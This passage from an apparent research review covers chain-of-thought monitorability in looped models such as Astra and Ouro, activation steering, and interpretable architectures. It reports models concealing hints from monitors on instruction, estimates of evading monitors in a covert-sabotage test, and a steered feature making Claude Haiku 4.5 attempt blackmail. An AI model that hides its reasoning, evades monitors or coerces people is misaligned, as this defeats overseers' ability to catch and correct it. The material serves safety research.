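The decline was steady only in the smaller model. In the larger one, all three scores rose at six passes before falling at eight. On health questions, the smaller model's score rose from 39 to 59 percent. Scores on the three tasks with a condition as the hint stayed at 89 percent or higher in both models. Averaged over all eight tasks, the score dropped by about 6 points in the smaller model and 5 in the larger. Without instructions to conceal, the average dropped by 2.3 and 0.3 points, respectively.

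Final answers sometimes became much less revealing with more passes, even when the chain of thought did not. On the preference task without a stress test, the score for Ouro-1.4B's final answers fell from 46 to 3 percent, while the score for its chain of thought stayed at 100 percent.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the declines came from worse performance or shorter reasoning. Across 32 combinations of task, model and stress test, changes in the monitorability score did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy (−0.13) or length (0.25). This is fairly weak evidence against either explanation, since a correlation among 32 cases must reach about 0.35 to be significant.

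The responses suggest that the models treated the hint differently as the number of passes increased. With four passes, they more often worked openly from the user's guess, while with more passes they tended to present the guess as a check on their own reasoning or leave it out. In one logic puzzle, the number of passages that used the guess fell from 22 to 6 and then to none. Wang and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate the pattern and do not claim to have found its cause.

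These results give little evidence that the extra passes took over reasoning that the model would otherwise have written down. If they had, the text should have become shorter or the answers better. The reasoning did not get systematically shorter, and average accuracy without hints rose by only about 2 points in the larger model and 1 in the smaller. On the logic questions, the larger model's accuracy without hints fell from 22 to 14 percent.

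Another explanation is that six and eight passes are outside the range Ouro was trained on. Its states drift at those settings, which could change how it follows an instruction to conceal something even if it does no more useful hidden reasoning. If Astra loops, it presumably uses a number of passes covered in its training. A fairer comparison would use models trained separately for each number of passes.

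The experiment is also small. Ouro, whose models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, was the only open family that Wang and colleagues knew of with strong reasoning and an adjustable loop count. The largest decline was on the logic task, which has 50 questions with four responses each. The scores cover even fewer questions because they include only those where the hint helped at all three depths. The team also tried Huginn, but it rarely used the hints and did not reliably follow the instructions to conceal them.

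### Looped models against ordinary ones

In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues set the looped Nanbeige4.2-3B against six ordinary models. They matched two of these to it by number of parameters, two by number of distinct layers and two by effective depth. The table gives the average scores over the eight tasks when the prompt directly asked for concealment:

| Model | Matched by | Effective depth | Score (%) |
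|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | – | 44 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Parameters | 32 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Parameters | 42 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Distinct layers | 24 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Distinct layers | 24 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effective depth | 40 | 79.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Effective depth | 47 | 75.4 |

The looped model came second here. Without instructions to conceal, it came first, with 81.4 percent against 66 to 77 percent for the others. Looping therefore doesn't automatically make a model's reasoning hard to monitor. But the models also differ in their training data, later training and capability. The ordinary models' scores are up to 13 points apart, which is more than enough to hide a moderate effect of looping. Nanbeige also makes only two passes, so its results are weak evidence about models that make eight or more.

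Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn, Alek Westover and a co-author that reported a less reassuring result. According to the post's title, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than normal ones in one setting.

### What Astra can do without writing

Testers don't need to know Astra's architecture to investigate Greenblatt's second question, whether Astra can reason unusually well without writing its reasoning down. According to Wang and colleagues, Neel Nanda showed in September 2026 that Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks without a chain of thought. Rohan Subramani found that it also does well on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

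Time horizons give a rough measure of this ability, and the trend is about one doubling a year. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Astra can't establish a jump above that trend, because they cover different sets of tasks. Taken at face value, they are between two and three and a half doublings apart, in less than a year.

Depth alone could in principle produce a jump of that size. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives an uncertain ratio for open-weight models, which implies that doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about six. Repeating existing layers would probably increase the horizon less.

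The amount of unwritten reasoning that would be dangerous depends on the task. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated-looking text, and infers that Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need 6 to 8 times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. If that is right, twice the depth of GPT-4 would make a limited difference. But a more capable model needs less written reasoning for the same task, even at the same depth.

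### Capability and training as rival explanations

More capable models make fewer mistakes while reasoning, so they need less text to find and correct them, which leaves an observer less to read. In earlier MonitorBench results, which Wang and colleagues cite, more capable models tended to be less monitorable. Astra is more capable than its predecessors and is reportedly looped, so either its capability or its looping could explain its lower monitorability.

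Pachocki gave his own account in November, when he and 14 colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They studied two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought. The second is chain-of-thought controllability, or how well a model can change its written reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding a certain word. High controllability is a bad sign because a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could also leave things out.

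Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and also with "some architectural changes". Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models get more intelligent. The study therefore supports Pachocki's view that monitorability is falling for several reasons, but architecture is one of them. The study's summary does not specify which architectural changes mattered or whether they included looping.

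The figures suggest that looping is not the only reason controllability has increased. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 1.7 percent of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent. The rate had already risen more than ninefold before Astra, the model that The Information described as looped, so something other than Astra's new architecture must have caused that earlier rise.

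Reinforcement learning may be part of the cause, though its effect is inconsistent. A March 2026 study, described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, found that one form of reinforcement learning cut controllability to less than a tenth during training. At the time, OpenAI regarded its models' low scores as good news for safety. By November, its researchers were reporting that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The two findings may concern different kinds of training or different models.

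According to Inc. Russia's summary of the November study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests. The summary also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, so developers have a financial reason to prefer the less readable option, whether or not it uses loops.

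Training can also restore some lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't directly learn to satisfy one.

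If training can move monitorability this much in both directions, comparing two finished models can't show what looping contributes. Researchers would have to train a looped model and an ordinary one of equal depth on the same data, give them the same later training, and test both. If Astra does loop, OpenAI could also run it with fewer passes and measure how its monitorability and its ability to answer without written reasoning change.

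## Steering a network through its activations

Developers can try to change a model's unwanted behaviour, which monitoring can only detect, by altering the model's activations as it runs. Control theory, the branch of engineering used to design autopilots and thermostats, has exact terms for describing what these interventions can achieve.

### Reachable states and the Kalman test

In control theory, a system has a state x, and someone outside it chooses the inputs u. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs takes the system there in finite time. The system is controllable if this holds for every starting state and every target. A linear system that moves in steps follows the rule

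x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

where A determines how the state develops by itself and B where the input enters. Starting from zero, n steps give

x(n) = B u(n−1) + AB u(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹B u(0)

The inputs can therefore only produce combinations of the columns of the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]. It follows that a system with n dimensions is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning n of its columns are linearly independent. This is the Kalman rank test. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) proves the same test for continuous-time systems.

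Suppose a state has two coordinates that both halve at every step, and the input enters only the first:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t)

Here B is (1, 0) and AB is (0.5, 0). Both lie on the same line, so the rank is 1 and no input affects x₂. If the first coordinate feeds the second, so that x₂(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.5 x₂(t), then AB becomes (0.5, 1), the rank is 2, and the single input can reach every state. For example, inputs of 1 and then −0.5 move the state from zero to (1, 0) and then to (0, 1).

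An input that can bring the system to a state can't always hold it there. On the next step, x₂ falls to 0.5 whatever the input is. In this system, the input can hold only states in which x₂ is twice x₁.

The test also doesn't measure how large the inputs must be. If the coupling were 0.001 instead of 1, the rank would still be 2, but reaching (0, 1) would take inputs of 1,000 and −500. *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (2013) describes a similar problem in chains of nodes with an input only at the first node. The chains pass Kalman's test at any length, but long ones are nearly impossible to control numerically.

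A trained network is nonlinear, so the test applies only near a particular state, where the network's Jacobian can stand in for A. For example, a layer that computes ReLU(h − 1) has a derivative of zero at h = 0. Under the linear approximation, changing h there has no effect, but adding 3 to h changes the output from 0 to 2. The Jacobian also differs between layers and between prompts. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses local linear approximations to calculate steering inputs and checks how well the Jacobians from different runs agree. In one comparison, the similarity of their dominant directions reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the layers between.

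Someone with full access to the activations can overwrite a layer's whole state, so reachability within that layer is trivial. The hard part is choosing a change that has the desired effect on many different prompts and leaves everything else intact. Reachability is a more serious question for people who can only write prompts.

### What prompts can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treated the prompt as the control input and the next token as the output. They searched for strings of at most 10 tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They found such a string at least 97 percent of the time when the chosen token was the one that came next in the passage, and at least 85 percent of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens. Sometimes four tokens were enough to turn one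 of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one.

These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. They come from 2023 models, including Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, and concern a single token. An optimization algorithm produced the strings, which a user wouldn't think of writing.

Results look worse with randomly sampled inputs and whole responses. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measure a property of the response, such as its length or formality, and divide the possible values into N bins. A model is controllable on a set of values if users can reach all of them from every initial prompt. To estimate what is reachable from one prompt, the researchers sample m inputs, where

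m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then hits every bin that a random input reaches with probability p or more. For 10 bins and p = δ = 0.05, this takes 104 samples. The guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it does not cover rare inputs such as the optimized strings of Bhargava and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues found that language and image models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the result depended heavily on the model and task.

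### Adding a vector to one layer

The simplest way to steer through activations uses the difference between two averages:

1. Collect texts that show the wanted property and texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both sets and save the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first. The result is the steering vector v.
4. While the model writes a response, replace the state h at that layer with h + αv at each token.
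5. Try several layers and strengths α, and measure both the wanted effect and the damage to the text.

Suppose the states for two cheerful texts are (3, 1) and (5, 3), and those for two neutral texts are (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so v is (3, 0). The second coordinate varies within both sets but has the same average in each, so it cancels out. If the cheerful texts were also longer than the neutral ones, v would probably also reflect the difference in text length, so the two sets need to match in everything except the property of interest.

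When the steering strength α is too large, the prompt has little effect on the model's output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect of steering on the output scores into αv itself, which the residual connections carry to the end of the network, and the response of the later layers. In a model that normalizes the final state, αv eventually dominates as α grows. For example, if v is (1, 0) and α is 100, the states (1, 2) and (2, −1), from two quite different prompts, become (101, 2) and (102, −1), which are almost identical after normalization.

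Adding a fixed vector changes the activations by the same amount whether or not they already have the desired property. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) relates steering to proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the remaining error. It proposes a PID controller, the standard design in industry, which also uses the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

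### Clamping a feature

Sparse autoencoders provide directions without anyone having to collect examples of each concept first. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, adopt from earlier work at Anthropic, the researcher encodes the activation x as features z, sets one feature z_f to a chosen value α, and decodes the result. The reconstruction is imperfect, so they add back the error e = x − x̂ from the unedited version. Because the decoder is linear, all this reduces to

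x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's decoder direction. Clamping is therefore a form of vector addition in which the push depends on the current state. If α is 10, a feature that is already at 3 gets a push of 7 and an inactive one gets a push of 10. Setting α to zero removes the feature.

### AxBench and its successors

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

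score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent response that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0, while ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. The researchers chose the strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

They also tested how well most methods detect a concept in a text, measured by AUROC. The table gives averages over the four layers:

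| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit of the activations. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, learns one direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to steer the model. Its steering score came close to that of prompting on the smaller model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on that model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's did not improve at one layer and fell at the other.

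With every method, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first and then fell, so beyond a certain point more strength reduced both the concept rating and instruction following.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because of how their features were labelled. The labels came from an automatic pipeline that, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, often describes individual tokens and misses broader concepts. A feature with the wrong label will fail the test even if it steers perfectly towards a different concept.

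Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each feature with the tags that users had given to the posts on which it was active, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and chose a separate strength for each. On several forums, clamping these features in the 9-billion-parameter model steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though usually not as well as prompting. The LoRA score isn't directly comparable, because it comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. But when only the concept rating was counted, the gap between clamping and prompting mostly closed, so the new labels do seem to describe what the features cause.

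Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and doubt its value in production. They see more use for it in research, as a causal test of a feature's label. Prompting has an advantage in comparisons with steering such as AxBench, because developers train these models to follow instructions. AxBench also doesn't test what happens when a model resists its instructions, where a method that bypasses the prompt might be more useful.

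### Why good readouts can be poor controls

In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than any other method in the table. One likely reason is that a probe's direction includes components that cancel noise. Suppose the state is (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is an unrelated signal. The probe direction (1, −1) recovers c exactly, but adding it to the state also lowers n, which disturbs whatever depends on n. Adding the mean difference, (1, 0), changes only c. For the same reason, Jørgensen and Hansen take a feature's direction from the decoder rather than the encoder.

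Choosing an autoencoder feature for how well it detects the concept didn't improve steering either. It raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

The best layer for detecting a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering. In Gemma 2 2B, ReFT-r1 detected concepts slightly better at layer 20 than at layer 10 (0.965 against 0.952) but steered better at layer 10 (0.633 against 0.509). In the 9B model, probes detected concepts slightly better at layer 31 than at layer 20 but steered slightly worse there. Results from only two layers per model aren't enough to identify the best layer for steering, but they show that probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to it.

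Part of the explanation is that information stays readable after the network has finished using it. Suppose attention in layer 10 copies a country from its name to the last token of the prompt. The residual stream at the original position may still hold the country 20 layers later, and a probe will find it there, but changing it at that position after layer 10 no longer affects the answer. An edit just before the output can change the answer without touching the place where the model recalled the fact, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the information was stored where the edit was made. Later components may also compensate for a change made in the right place, an effect called self-repair.

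Looking at what a feature feeds into can help predict its effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two transcoder features that both respond to the colour green and promote words for it. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. This second feature connects mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

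The researchers then assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and the score was the position of the correct one, from 0 for first to 1 for last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
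| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and the downstream connections helped somewhat. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and 10 groups are too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic also used the method on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of these had downstream features that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that one made the model attempt blackmail when researchers strengthened it.

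### Steering inside a loop

In a looped model, a researcher also has to choose the pass. A toy loop with a single number as its state shows why this matters:

h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + e

Adding 1 to the state once creates a difference that halves on every pass. After eight passes the difference is 1/256, or about 0.004, so the intervention is hardly noticeable in the final state. Adding 1 on every pass instead makes the difference settle at 2, as increasing the input e by 1 would.

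If the factor were 0.9, a single push would still have a strength of 0.43 after eight passes, and a push repeated on every pass would settle at 10. A strength that works in an ordinary model may therefore be too weak in a looped model if the researcher applies it once, and too strong if the software adds it every time the shared layer runs.

Real loops are not linear, so a large change to the state could also move it towards a different fixed point, with a lasting effect. Still, when Wang and Reid replaced Huginn's injected input at pass 12, it answered the new prompt, somewhat as the toy model would. In a loop that keeps receiving its input, changing the input may give more lasting control than changing the state.

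Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, steered loops with a learned linear map J instead of a fixed vector. Their main model, a two-layer block F that runs six times, finds the node eight steps along a path. The researchers froze its weights and added one more pass with an altered starting state:

h(t+1) = F(J(h(t)))

One map was trained to make this pass move one node further, and another to make it move two. J changes each token's state separately, so only the block can look up the path. On new graphs, the first map reached its target in 99.6 percent of cases, compared with 48.2 percent for an extra pass without steering. The second map reached its target in 98.2 percent. The same weights can therefore perform different steps depending on the state that enters them.

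Control weakened when the researchers reused a map. Applying the one-step map twice gave the right node in 93.6 percent of cases, but on a separate set of graphs, accuracy had fallen to 56.3 percent by the third use. Maps trained for repeated use worked for more passes but still failed on longer runs. In one task, the model had to determine whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, using one pass per bit. A map trained on strings of 20 to 40 bits raised one model's accuracy from 45 to 74 percent on strings of 101 to 500 bits, but lowered it from 48 to 36 percent on strings of 505 to 1,000. In a separate set of path-following models, whose maps were trained for 16 passes, accuracy was 97 percent on passes 9 to 16 and 35 percent on passes 17 to 32. The toy loop doesn't explain this failure, because the map acts again on every pass. More likely, each steered pass leaves the state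 a little further from those on which the map was trained.

The researchers ran the model on the same input with each map and swapped the attention patterns of the block's second layer between the runs. With the pattern from the two-step run, the one-step run gave the two-step answer 65.9 percent of the time, up from 0.1 percent. The maps therefore work largely by changing where the block attends.

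The method also worked on Ouro-2.6B, in a task about who holds a letter after a series of transfers. The researchers lightly fine-tuned Ouro on one to four transfers, froze it, and trained a linear map on one to eight. With the map applied before the second, third and fourth passes, Ouro correctly answered 251 of 256 questions about eight transfers, compared with none without the map. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers.

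What a map can achieve depends on how the model was trained. Wu, Hu and Zhang trained five pairs of path-following models that differed only in whether they received feedback on every pass or just on the last:

| Feedback during training | One step further (%) | Two steps further (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On every pass | 100 | 13.2 |
| On the last pass only | 66.5 | 50.5 |

Models trained with feedback on every pass learned to take one step at a time, and the maps could rarely make them take two at once. The researchers conclude that J selects among computations the block has already learned rather than creating new ones. But the maps are also trained on the task, so they may do more than select, particularly in Ouro, where the map was trained on questions about eight transfers while the model's own fine-tuning stopped at four. The experiments cover narrow tasks with one correct answer, so they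 don't show whether the maps could steer a looped language model's tone or willingness to refuse in the same way.

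## Restricting the architecture so that it can be understood

Steering is limited to the features and circuits that ordinary training produces. Developers can instead restrict a network while they build or train it, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero or by making it identify certain concepts before it produces an answer. Such restrictions usually reduce performance somewhat, and a trained network can often satisfy them and still be hard to understand.

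### Sparse weights

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each MLP neuron reads from nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. Superposition also creates connections between unrelated features, called interference weights. These can make features look functionally linked even when they never interact on real text, according to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

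Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most connections during training. The team, at OpenAI, used this procedure:

1. Start with a dense network and update its weights as usual.
2. After each update, keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower the share of weights kept, usually over the first half of training, until it reaches the target.

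In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At many points in the network, the researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. Most of the models had eight layers, and all were trained on Python code.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream) that could do the task while all other nodes stayed fixed at their average activation. They measured the size of this circuit by counting the nonzero weights connecting its nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged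 performance, so the model needed them to do the tasks.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening quote, the first MLP computes two signals. One is positive for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second, which determines whether the closing quote is single or double. The four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

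Another circuit made a failure predictable. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two brackets with a signal of 1 each give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100, so the model should miss the nesting in long lists. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and counts having to train a new model as another drawback. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. But the team could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*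 still described this as a challenge in November 2026. In more complex tasks, concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP step. In part of the training, inputs passed through the early part of one model and the later part of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and they call the results preliminary.

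### Whether sparse circuits are faithful

A small circuit that performs a task may still differ from the one the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main finding on two of three English-language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then searched for a circuit that could perform a nonsense task, writing "when" after a clause about a person with a female name and "is" after one about a person with a male name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. The real version of the task, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

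On another task, each sentence named two people of opposite gender, and the circuit had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. Choosing the opposite of the second person's gender works equally well on such sentences. Many of the 77 successful searches found only this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the shortcut alone. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

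Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. His results may therefore overstate the problem in OpenAI's circuits. One reader, commenting on the post, suggests removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes during the search, so that the search can't depend on one convenient combination of removals.

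Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of circuits in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, and a language model wrote a short rule describing where this changed the predictions, such as near verbs of speaking. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. On new text, 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models had rules that passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training makes the remaining weights easier to explain, but most still have no simple explanation of this kind.

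Restricting an existing model takes less compute than training a restricted one from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes attention sparse without worsening the model's predictions. Fewer components then take part in each behaviour, though the weights in the MLPs stay dense.

### Sparse activations and softmax linear units

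Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight strongest activations for each token. They tested the neurons by having a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in other texts.

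| Model | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|
| Eight active neurons | 86.6 |
| Dense, equally wide | 66.7 |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 60.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 |

At this size, making the MLP sparser seems to require a moderate increase in width. An MLP with 8 active neurons must be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to predict text equally well. When the team trained a smaller, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, which made the same computation much harder to interpret.

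Softmax linear units, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, encourage sparse activations without a fixed limit. They multiply each neuron's value by its share in a softmax over all neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

In a layer with four neurons, the function turns the values (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (2, 2, 2, 2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both inputs have length 4, but the outputs have lengths of about 3.8 and 1. The function therefore shrinks features spread across several neurons more than features that have a neuron to themselves. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the function increased the share of MLP neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

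But Korznikov and colleagues point out that weaker activations can hide neurons with several meanings instead of eliminating them. Later weights can amplify the four values of 0.5 and recover the feature. Someone who examines only the strongest activations then sees neurons that seem to have one meaning each and misses the rest of the computation.

How much such restrictions help also depends on how hard ordinary neurons are to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons in ordinary language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits using neurons directly. But a circuit of few neurons can still be hard to explain if each neuron has several meanings.

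### Bilinear layers

To know what an ordinary MLP does, researchers need to know which of its nonlinear functions are active on an input. A bilinear layer has no such functions. It multiplies two linear maps of the input, coordinate by coordinate:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, and the weights alone determine which products count. For example, if one row of W is (1, 0) and the matching row of V is (0, 1), the output is x₁x₂. This can be rewritten as

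x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The output increases along the direction (1, 1) and decreases along (1, −1). These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix that describes the output. Researchers can calculate such eigenvectors for any bilinear layer without running the model on any text.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found that a few eigenvectors often accounted for most of an output in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They describe bilinear layers as performing competitively. But the architecture doesn't guarantee readable eigenvectors. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that they were clearer when training used added noise and a penalty on large weights.

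Depth limits this analysis. One bilinear layer gives products of two coordinates, two layers give products of up to four, and ten layers give products of up to 1,024. Attention and normalization complicate the formula further. Researchers can analyze each layer from its weights, but they still need other methods to find out how the layers work together.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model must express its input in terms chosen by people before it can answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions:

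ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g predicts the concepts ĉ from the input x, and f predicts the answer ŷ from the concepts alone. A bird classifier might first estimate whether the bird has a hooked beak and red wings. If it gets the beak wrong, a user can correct that concept and rerun f to get a new answer.

The concepts may carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. If f receives a probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another, a person reads "hooked beak" both times, but f can use the difference to distinguish the species. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to predict "male" encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage doesn't lower the model's accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it. It makes corrections unreliable, because changing a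 concept also changes the extra information encoded in it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the answer. The second kind is present when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The predicted concept Ĉ then reveals more about the answer Y than the true concept C does.

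A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the answer in four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before f receives it. Each concept can then carry at most one bit, compared with about 6.6 bits for a probability with two decimal places. But ten yes-or-no concepts still have 1,024 combinations, so a model could encode other information by giving irrelevant concepts incorrect values. Checking the concepts against correct labels would reveal this.

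Designers also have to choose the right concepts. If they leave out a concept the task needs, accuracy falls, so some designs let extra information bypass the bottleneck. Removing the bypass can substantially reduce performance, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A general language model would need a very long list of concepts. Its written chain of thought is a looser bottleneck that needs no list, but words can also carry information beyond their usual meaning.

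### Confining a capability to chosen weights

To remove a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses, developers need to know which weights it depends on, but not necessarily how it works. Gradient routing controls which weights a capability depends on by restricting which ones each training example can update. *Gradient Routing* (2024) explains that developers can apply the method to whole modules or to individual neurons and parameters.

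*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) adds a module for each restricted subject, made up of a small MLP in every layer. Text on virology, for example, runs through the main network and the virology module. It always updates the module but only sometimes updates the main network. General text always updates the main network, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the network works with or without it. Developers can remove the virology capability by switching off its module.

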